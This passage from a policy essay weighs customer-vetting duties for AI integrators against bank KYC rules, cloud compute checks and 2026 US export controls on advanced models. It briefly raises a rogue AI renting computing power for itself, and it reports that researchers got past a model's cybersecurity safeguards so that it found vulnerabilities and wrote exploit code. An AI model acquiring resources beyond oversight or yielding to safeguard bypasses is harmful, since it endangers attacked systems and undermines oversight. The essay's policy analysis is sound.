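5. It keeps records and reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, for instance because nobody can tell where their money comes from.

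A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to confirm that a legal entity stood behind each account, partly to stop a rogue AI system from renting computing power for itself.

They acknowledge the plan's limits. A cloud company can ask customers to state their purpose but can't easily verify the answers, and some services make it technically impossible for the company to see what a customer is doing. Customers might divide a project so that each part stays below the threshold, and antitrust law may limit how far competing cloud companies can share the information that would expose this. Customers can also use shell companies to hide who owns them. The plan leaves out smaller models, some of which raise concerns about chemical weapons or hacking, and it does not settle how to oversee the computing power used to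 run finished models. Most integrators use models that someone else has already trained, so the plan would rarely apply to them or their customers.

Computing power is also an unusually easy case. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, and orders above it are usually negotiated with a sales team. An integrator's customers may sign up with a credit card in two minutes, and their danger doesn't grow steadily with how much they buy, since an intruder may need only one good answer. A threshold for integrators would have to depend on what the product can do.

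Egan and Heim suggested combining the plan with a broader scheme, so that all cloud customers would face light checks and those above the threshold would face thorough ones. This tiered approach transfers more easily to integrators.

### The Commerce Department's cloud proposal

In January 2024, under executive orders from 2021 and 2023, the US Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American firms that rent out servers and other basic computing resources. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would require each firm to have a written Customer Identification Program suited to its services and risks.

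The firm would collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would then verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% test as Egan and Heim. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them was unnecessary and too burdensome. The firm would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

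BIS would treat an American reseller as a provider with the same duties, though the reseller could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement instead of writing its own. An American provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent programme, and the provider would have to give BIS a copy of that programme within ten days of a request, according to an analysis published by JD Supra.

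Under the rule BIS proposed, a firm's duty to report a training run depends on what it knows, and knowledge includes what the firm deliberately avoids finding out. A similar definition in a law for integrators would remove much of the legal advantage that a firm can now gain by never reviewing its customers' activity.

Some commenters told BIS that malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity checks, while others supported collecting records across as many services as possible. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* highlighted the significant civil and criminal penalties.

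The proposal appears never to have become law. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as not yet enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from 2026, still describes the final rule as pending.

Since then, US policy has focused on Chinese access to chips. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A compulsory rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according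 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule therefore gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but not to check whether a small customer is a criminal.

None of these measures would make an integrator check the people who buy a finished AI product. The 2024 proposal comes closest as read by VOVE ID, which applies it to gateways that pass requests to language models. But VOVE ID sells identity checks, and its reading is doubtful because BIS defined the covered services as ones on which customers can run software of their choice.

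### A graded duty for the code-security firm

A law for integrators could combine Egan and Heim's light and thorough checks with the Commerce Department's treatment of resellers. The table shows how such a law could require more checks as the code-security firm adds more powerful functions to its assistant. Each row adds to the checks in the row above.

| What the customer can do | Checks before access | Duties afterwards |
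|---|---|---|
| Get explanations and repairs for short pieces of code | Company name and registration number, a working contact, means of payment, sanctions lists | Keep records and look into complaints |
| Search a whole program for flaws that an intruder could exploit | Beneficial owners, stated purpose, evidence that the customer owns the code or has permission to test it | Repeat the checks when the ownership or purpose changes |
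| Test live systems and demonstrate that a flaw works | Names of individual users, written permission from the owner of each system | Compare activity with the stated purpose, suspend accounts that don't fit it, and report suspected crimes |

The reseller would have to run the same checks on its own buyers. It would give the firm a separate identifier for each buyer and show the firm its checking programme on request. The firm would not need to know the buyers' names, but it would have to stop supplying a reseller that ran no checks. A small reseller could adopt the firm's programme.

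The basic check would stop few determined intruders, but it would leave a record for investigators. The buyer who wanted to get into the hospital would find the higher levels harder to pass, because he would have to explain what the code was for and then show the hospital's permission.

Grading the checks keeps the cost down. Suppose the levels cost the firm $5, $150 and $2,000 per customer each year, and that 340 of its 400 customers need only the first, 50 the second and 10 the third. The firm would pay $29,200 a year, against $800,000 if it put everyone through the full checks. If 10,000 integrators each spent $29,200, the total would be $292 million. Preventing about 30 break-ins a year that would each have done $10 million of damage would cover that cost. But if nine in ten refused intruders got help elsewhere, integrators would have to refuse about 300 a year to prevent those 30 break-ins.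 These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost to honest customers whom firms wrongly turn away.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to make an integrator pay whenever a customer does harm, or to penalise it for skipping a required check even if no harm follows. Penalising skipped checks would work better for integrators because so few break-ins will be traced to them. Huang finds that when the police catch fewer offenders, gatekeepers meant to stop offenders have less reason to try, even if courts compensate with harsher sentences. An inspector could check the code-security firm's records without waiting for a break-in.

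### How integrators differ from banks

Anyone can quickly start an integrator, without the licence that a bank needs and can lose. Supporters of a vetting duty can reply that most integrators need access to a provider's model, which the provider can withdraw. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how American regulators already require private firms to write contracts that let them inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. A regulator could likewise require model providers to put vetting duties in their contracts and to inspect the integrators with the riskiest products. Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system of this kind creates unaccountable power. This is a concern here because some providers compete with the integrators they would inspect. The system also would not cover integrators that use open-weight models.

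Banks are also comparatively few, and their supervisors know where to find them. There are thousands of integrators, no regulator has a list of them, and a product can change from harmless to risky when its maker adds a feature. Limiting the stricter duties to a short list of dangerous functions would help, because firms offering those functions could register and the rest could ignore the scheme. The regulator would still have to look for firms that should have registered, and it would have to impose penalties. Egan and Heim recount that even American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until one received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

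The hardest objection to answer is that integrators see less of what their customers are doing than banks do. A bank transfer has a sender, a recipient and an amount, and investigators can often follow the money from one bank to the next. But an integrator can't tell from a request to find flaws in some code who owns the code or what the customer will do with the answer. An integrator that hosts its product can look for suspicious patterns, but much of what matters happens outside the product. It also can't take back a list of flaws, whereas a bank can freeze money that is still in an account. Checks before the sale are therefore more important for integrators than for banks, although the customer has not yet done anything that could reveal bad intentions.

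### What the evidence would have to show

Someone could accept Kraakman's theory and still reject this duty on the facts. The duty is worthwhile only if a significant number of criminals get help from integrators' products that they could not easily get elsewhere. Checks by small firms must also stop or discourage a fair share of these criminals, including those who lie about their purpose or hide behind a company, without turning away many honest customers. Finally, a regulator must be able to tell a firm that checks its customers from one that only files the forms.

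## The case for governments choosing who gets the strongest models

On one view, companies should supply the most dangerous AI models only to customers the government has approved, because neither the model provider nor the integrator is fit to decide who should have them. Britain controls rifle sales this way. A dealer may sell a rifle to a member of the public only if the buyer holds a certificate from the police. Banks have more freedom, since they must follow many rules when they open an account but still choose their own customers.

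Intelligence agencies may know that a respectable company is a front for a hostile state, but often can't tell a private firm how they know. A government can also bind every provider in the country, so that a buyer refused by one can't go to another. And officials don't lose revenue when they reject a customer, as a provider or integrator does.

The United States tried a version of this in 2026. Officials were worried about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, which is close to what the hypothetical code-security firm sells.

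### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Until June, the companies themselves chose who got their strongest models. In April, Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic let only the US government and a few dozen trusted security and technology companies test the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

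President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, Federal Register), on 2 June. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to select those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

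Officials could therefore help choose customers but had no power to refuse one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic relied on restricting access to a small number of Glasswing partners.

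Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says that officials had the NSA check the findings and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive asked for more time and information. In FOX Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official later called the company's response reckless and said it had damaged trust.

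In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check nationality at such short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

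| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nothing yet | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign national | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Exempted a list of trusted partners | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others under discussion |

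Mythos, the more dangerous model, became available again before Fable. This order follows from the idea that the state should choose the customers. Officials could go through a list of about 100 institutions that wanted Mythos. They couldn't vet Fable's users this way because Anthropic had offered it to hundreds of millions of people, so Fable had to wait until its safeguards satisfied officials.

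Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

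On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. It did this at the administration's request, without needing a letter. Participation was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government about a release.

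### The trusted-partner list

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says they include major companies and government agencies, and Anthropic called them organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the model would end up with someone else.

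The public knows little else about the criteria. The executive order adds that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Ties to China evidently count against a company, since Semafor reported American concern that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to the country, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. The code-security firm could not tell from any of this whether to apply, or what to change if officials turned it down.

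The list remained after the controls ended. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, but the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. In early August the White House said it had finished the framework that the June order called for, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

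By September, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, but outsiders could not tell how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the big companies were the ones that had read the rules, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

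In the latest step, on 3 December, leaders of AI companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and also accepted deadlines for internal controls on model safety, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These measures may make the models safer, but they don't establish how a company can become a trusted partner.

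Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A published test of cyber capabilities could reveal what the NSA knows about weaknesses in American systems. The government has much less reason to hide what it asks of applicants. Front companies could use published criteria to prepare their answers, but so could rural hospitals, which the order names among the organisations that agencies should help to get these tools.

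### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The letter of 12 June relied on export law, but many lawyers doubt that the law covers using a model from abroad. Sending a controlled machine to another country is clearly an export, but it is much less clear that anything is exported when a Canadian types a question into a model on an American server.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give some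 factual support for using the second power, but it finds no precedent for applying that power to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

BIS itself had taken a narrower view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

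To apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian employee there, the law treats this as an export to Canada. This applies only if the technology is released, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model releases nothing. The user never sees the model's source code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as release.

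Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer might count as technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. But the letter controlled the models and did not identify any such answers or items.

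The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress in June, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is at most weak evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. A rule on data centres that BIS issued in November avoids the problem by controlling the sale of the chips.

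The dispute matters for vetting because, if every answer from a controlled model is an export, an integrator must know the nationality of each person who uses its product. No duty modelled on banking would require this. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to other companies' cloud products, particularly tools that find software vulnerabilities.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose integrator that builds AI tools for lawyers, had used Fable 5 in its platform, and the order cut off its developers in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the statutes. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials,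 which a separate law protects from some trade controls.

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement a week later. American courts normally do not rule on a dispute that is over, but they make an exception when the government could easily do the same thing again. No ruling or dismissal was known by early December, and the government's claim to this power remains untested.

### What integrators could and could not do

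If the code-security firm had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have lost the model without warning on a Friday evening. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the firm could have switched to an older one if its engineers had made switching easy and its subscribers had been willing to accept weaker results.

Vetting customers would not have solved the firm's problem. The firm does not know the citizenship of its subscribers' staff, let alone of the reseller's buyers. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* observes that global firms might have to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship instead of by job. Even an integrator with proof that all its users were American would have lost access, because Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according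 to HSF Kramer. This might allow a more selective cutoff next time, but users would lose some privacy.

Customers who bought from Anthropic directly got Fable back on 1 July, while those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and said it would pass blocked requests to a weaker model. Both an integrator that sells code repairs and its honest subscribers would notice the difference.

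HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for suddenly losing access to a model. This is sensible, but a firm with a dozen employees may not be able to afford to test a second model as thoroughly as the first.

A place on the trusted-partner list would solve only part of the firm's problem. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation. The June exemption covered the listed organisations and their foreign employees, but it did not mention their customers. A listed integrator could have let its Indian engineer use Mythos 5, but would apparently have needed a licence to offer it to a subscriber in Canada.

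A government that approves an integrator has checked only that firm, not its subscribers or the reseller's buyers, who may include an intruder. Officials could forbid the firm to build Mythos into anything it sells, but that would keep the model from all the honest subscribers as well as the intruder. Otherwise somebody has to vet the customers, and the obvious candidate is the integrator. Government selection can therefore replace an integrator's checks only where the approved organisations use the model themselves.

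### Did the government choose better?

The 2026 trial gives limited support to the claim that governments know more. Anthropic tested whether weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and many did. Every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the research, also told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order.

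Perhaps the NSA knew of something worse that might justify the shutdown, but the government has not published any better evidence, so outsiders can't check. The South Korean partner is a better example of what a state might add. Anthropic had accepted the company, but American officials apparently saw a worrying connection to China. Even in that case, the public doesn't know whether the connection was dangerous.

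The administration also treated companies differently, giving Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that it was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, without law, process or oversight. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the review framework would leave out cheaper open models. That spares small developers, but it also lets people get around the list once such models become capable enough. The list also gives the US government no control over who uses Chinese models.

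The government had no commercial interest in selling Mythos, but it was already in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to lift its limits on military use. That dispute may not have caused the June order, and the similar restriction on OpenAI is some evidence that it didn't. Published criteria would help to settle the question, because a rejected company could then compare itself with those on the list. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company was rejected unfairly or because it had a real security problem.

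Many of these faults come from improvisation, and a statute could correct them. It could require notice, written reasons and a right of appeal, and let a judge see classified evidence in private. Anthropic accepts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if a transparent and fair statutory process governs the decision. OpenAI is more reluctant, and has said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default.

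Officials normally see neither the requests nor the sign-ups, and a statute could not give them knowledge they lack. The case for letting a government choose depends on whether it can use its own intelligence to identify dangerous users whom both companies would have accepted, while the capability is still hard to get elsewhere.

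## Whether bank customer checks work

A government can check a hundred or so organisations itself, but firms would have to vet everyone else. Banks have vetted customers under legal duties for more than thirty years, with mixed results. Banks and the firms that set up companies often fail to find out who a customer really is, and they scrutinise risky customers barely more than others. Checks have worked better where an authority tested them or acted on the results.

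### What a bank has to do

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF can't fine a bank, but it inspects countries and can put those with serious failings on a public blacklist. Nearly every country has turned its standards into law. Under those laws, a bank takes seven steps:

1. It identifies the customer and checks the details against a reliable document, such as a passport or a company's registration papers.
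2. If the customer is a company, it identifies the beneficial owners, usually by a stake of at least 25% or control in some other way.
3. It rates the customer's risk, based on such things as country, line of business and ownership.
4. It makes enhanced checks on high-risk customers. It may ask where their money came from, and a senior manager may have to approve the account.
5. It monitors transactions, mostly with software that looks for payments out of keeping with what it knows about the customer.
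6. It reports suspicious activity to a government financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN, part of the Treasury. It must not tell the customer.
7. It keeps its records, typically for at least five years after the customer leaves, so that investigators can use them.

A bank that skips these steps risks fines, prosecution and, in extreme cases, its licence.

The 25% threshold keeps the search for owners manageable, but it misses some owners. If five people each own a fifth of a company, none of them meets the ownership test. If nobody controls the company in another way, the bank records a senior manager instead.

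FATF also expects banks to check riskier customers more closely, which it calls the risk-based approach. A bank that asks every customer the same questions does not serve the purpose of the rules, even if it completes every form.

### Researchers who posed as customers

The best evidence comes from the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, who first studied the firms that set up companies for clients. Some of these companies are shells, which have no real business but can still hold bank accounts. If the firm selling a shell doesn't ask who is buying it, the police may never find the owner.

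In their first experiment, Global Shell Games, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to nearly 3,800 firms around the world in 2010 and 2011. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the buyer would need. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that about 60% of the emails got no answer. In 22% of the replies, the firm asked for no identification. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, also counts replies in which the firm asked only for uncertified documents, and puts the share that fell short of the international standard at 48%.

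The team varied the emails at random to see whether firms reacted to warning signs. The table gives some results for firms outside the United States, based on Zimmerman's figures.

| What the email suggested | Emails sent | No answer | Refused | Asked for identification | Asked for none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless customer from a rich country with little corruption | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 35.3% | 8.7% |
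| A customer who would pay extra for secrecy | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 31.8% | 6.0% |
| A government procurement consultant from a very corrupt country | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 29.1% | 8.9% |
| A customer with links to terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 26.4% | 5.4% |

The procurement consultant looked like someone hiding bribes, yet he could get an untraceable company as easily as the harmless customer could. Firms did respond differently to signs of terrorism, but mostly by not answering. They did not refuse or ask for identification more often.

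Firms that sell shell companies were more willing to do so without identification in rich countries than in tax havens. In offshore centres, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms on average to find one that would sell a company without identification. The figure was 12 in developing countries and about 10 in members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found OECD firms less compliant in *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. American firms ignored most of the emails, but 274 of the 336 replies that offered a company included no request for identification.

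The havens' better record is some of the strongest evidence that rules can work. Rich countries had pressed them for years to tighten their laws. Findley and colleagues compared each country's laws in 2010 with its firms' behaviour and found that firms complied better in countries with stricter laws, though the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The most important exception was the United States, where firms complied much less than expected from its laws.

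Firms also seem to care about who enforces a rule. When emails to American firms mentioned that the IRS, the federal tax authority, enforced disclosure, the share of emails that led to an offer without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning FATF's standards reduced it only to 9.8%. Zimmerman concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the firms, and that the cost of complying can't be prohibitive if firms in poor countries do it.

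The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification had risen from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and fully compliant replies had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two groups of firms differed, so the decline may not be real, but a decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement. FATF's president complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box approach".

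The checks give less protection against a persistent customer than these rates suggest. If each email has a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, 22 emails give a 90% chance. Reducing *p* to 1% would raise the number needed to about 230, which would be tedious but feasible to send.

### Banks did little better

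The researchers then tested banks, this time with real companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) explains that they set up twelve companies in places associated with different risks. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, Pakistan represented terrorism, and the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax evasion. Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. The researchers asked roughly 5,000 banks to open accounts, and mentioned annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

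*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that the banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. PoliSciData's *Global Experiment*, a summary of the published article, instead describes the banks as moderately responsive to risk, but with small effects. The banks again reacted most clearly to terrorism, refusing or not replying more often.

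In about a third of the replies in which banks asked for documents, they did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. Some of these banks might have accepted the passport of whoever was handling the paperwork.

An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), reports that banks answered 23% of 15,563 emails. Most of the silent banks probably ignore all such emails, rather than using silence to politely turn down risky customers. When the team sent the banks harmless questions before the experiment, such as whether they served international customers, about 75% did not answer.

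More surprisingly, the banks treated a company with $30 million in revenue no better than one with $500,000. They showed no sign of the leniency towards profitable clients that critics of gatekeeper duties worry about. Findley and colleagues think routine may explain the result better than greed. Large organisations write standard procedures so that staff don't have to use their own judgment, but the risk-based approach depends on judgment. If this explanation is right, larger fines may only make banks follow the same checklist more carefully.

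The experiment shows what banks asked for in reply to a first email, but not whether they would have noticed something wrong later, when customers began moving money.

The researchers also approached about 7,000 smaller firms that set up companies and help clients open accounts. ICIJ reports that these firms were even less sensitive to risk than the banks. Integrators are more like these firms than like banks, because many are small, sell online to strangers and rarely hear from a regulator. A duty modelled on banking might therefore produce results closer to these firms' than to the banks'.

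### How much criminal money the authorities recover

Critics of the banking rules often cite the tiny share of criminal money that the authorities recover. UN News (2011) reported a UN estimate that they seize and freeze much less than 1% of illicit flows, and OCCRP puts the share at about 0.2%. The main sources for Europe are Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) and *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023). Agence Europe saw a 2026 paper from Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council that has a newer estimate of criminal income. Pol (2020) argues against the rules worldwide in *Anti-money laundering*.

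| Place and period | Recovered each year | Estimated criminal income each year | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion frozen, of which about half confiscated | €110 billion | 2.2% frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
| EU, 2020–2021 | €4.1 billion seized | €92 billion to €188 billion | 2.2% to 4.4% seized |
| EU, 2026 paper | Not given | At least €139 billion | Under 2% confiscated |
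| World, Pol's estimate | $3 billion | $3 trillion | 0.1% |

All of these figures depend on an estimate of criminal income, which nobody can count. The €4.1 billion for 2020 and 2021 is 4.4% of the lower estimate and 2.2% of the higher one. Paulic reports in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* that Europol considered even the higher estimate too low and put the true share below 2%. In its 2016 report, Europol warned that many such estimates are "mythical numbers" built on unclear data and methods. The amounts recovered are uncertain too. For that report, Europol extrapolated to the whole EU from figures supplied by only 21 national offices on frozen assets and 15 on confiscated ones.

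Even with better data, the recovery rate would not measure what bank checks do, which is the larger problem. Police seize cash, cars and houses in cases where no bank noticed anything. Criminals spend some of their income on further crimes without putting it in a bank. And if a check discourages someone from laundering money, there is nothing to seize.

Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol as putting the cost of compliance for banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol admits that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive, but even large errors would not close the gap. If the authorities recovered three times as much and compliance cost half as much, businesses would still spend nearly $17 for every dollar recovered.

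But the main purpose of the rules is to prevent crime, not to recover money. On Pol's figures, they would cover their cost if they reduced criminal income by about 10%, counting each dollar that criminals earn as a dollar of harm. Nobody has shown whether they reduce it that much. Pol's best point is that governments have run this system since 1990 without setting a measurable target for reducing crime.

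### Two studies of one American rule

A rule's effect is easier to see when it starts in some places and not in others. Until 2016, a person could buy an American house in cash through a shell company without telling any authority who the real buyer was. Banks and mortgage lenders had to check their customers, but a cash buyer needed neither. In January 2016 FinCEN announced orders requiring title insurance companies to report the beneficial owners behind such purchases. The first orders took effect on 1 March and covered homes costing at least $1 million in Miami-Dade County and $3 million in Manhattan. By the end of 2018 the programme had spread to twenty more counties, with lower minimum prices.

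Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala compared purchases before and after the orders took effect, using data from 17 states and Washington, DC. In ProMarket (2018), they estimate that companies' cash purchases fell by 66%, or $45 billion a year. If most of those buyers left because they could no longer hide their names, a simple duty to ask was enough to drive them away.

The fall wasn't confined to the counties with orders, however. Purchases dropped nationwide, which Hundtofte and Rantala put down to fear of further regulation.

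In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) used the same underlying data over a longer period (2014 to 2019). They compared changes in the targeted counties with changes in counties that had no order yet, so that they would not mistake a national trend for an effect of the orders. They found no sustained effect on the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies. Purchases also did not bunch just below the price limits, the way they do when buyers want to avoid a property tax. Purchases by newly formed companies, and by companies registered in secretive states such as Delaware, did not fall either.

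A later study argues that the earlier one probably misidentified which buyers were companies, and that its large effect disappears once the error is corrected. The later study's account is more convincing. A sudden drop in places that had no new rule could mean that buyers everywhere were scared off, but faulty records would produce much the same pattern.

Collin and colleagues blame weak enforcement for the lack of a visible effect. Title companies may have complied only in part, nobody visibly checked the names they reported, and the government had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the data. A dishonest buyer could give a false name, or even his own, and reasonably expect no consequences. Collin and colleagues also considered whether there was too little dirty money in these markets for any effect to show, but journalists' investigations and an internal FinCEN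 evaluation suggested that plenty was still arriving.

For integrators, this is a warning about the easiest vetting duty, which would be to collect each customer's name and keep it on file. The code-security firm could do that for all 400 subscribers and deter none of them, unless somebody checked the names or used them after a break-in.

### Where checks have changed behaviour

Collin and colleagues also cite research in which transparency worked. In Singapore, limits on moving cash across the border and tighter rules for estate agents lowered the prices of homes bought by people with links to offshore shell companies. Several studies find that sharing tax information between countries greatly reduced the wealth people held offshore. Others find that tax evaders came forward once they could no longer count on anonymity.

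Tax authorities have an advantage over most users of bank data because they can compare what a foreign bank reports with what account holders declared, then bill them for any unpaid tax. Evaders know this, so the information deters them even before anyone reads it. A record of who bought an AI product allows no such obvious comparison, because honest customers and intruders would both appear in it as ordinary subscribers.

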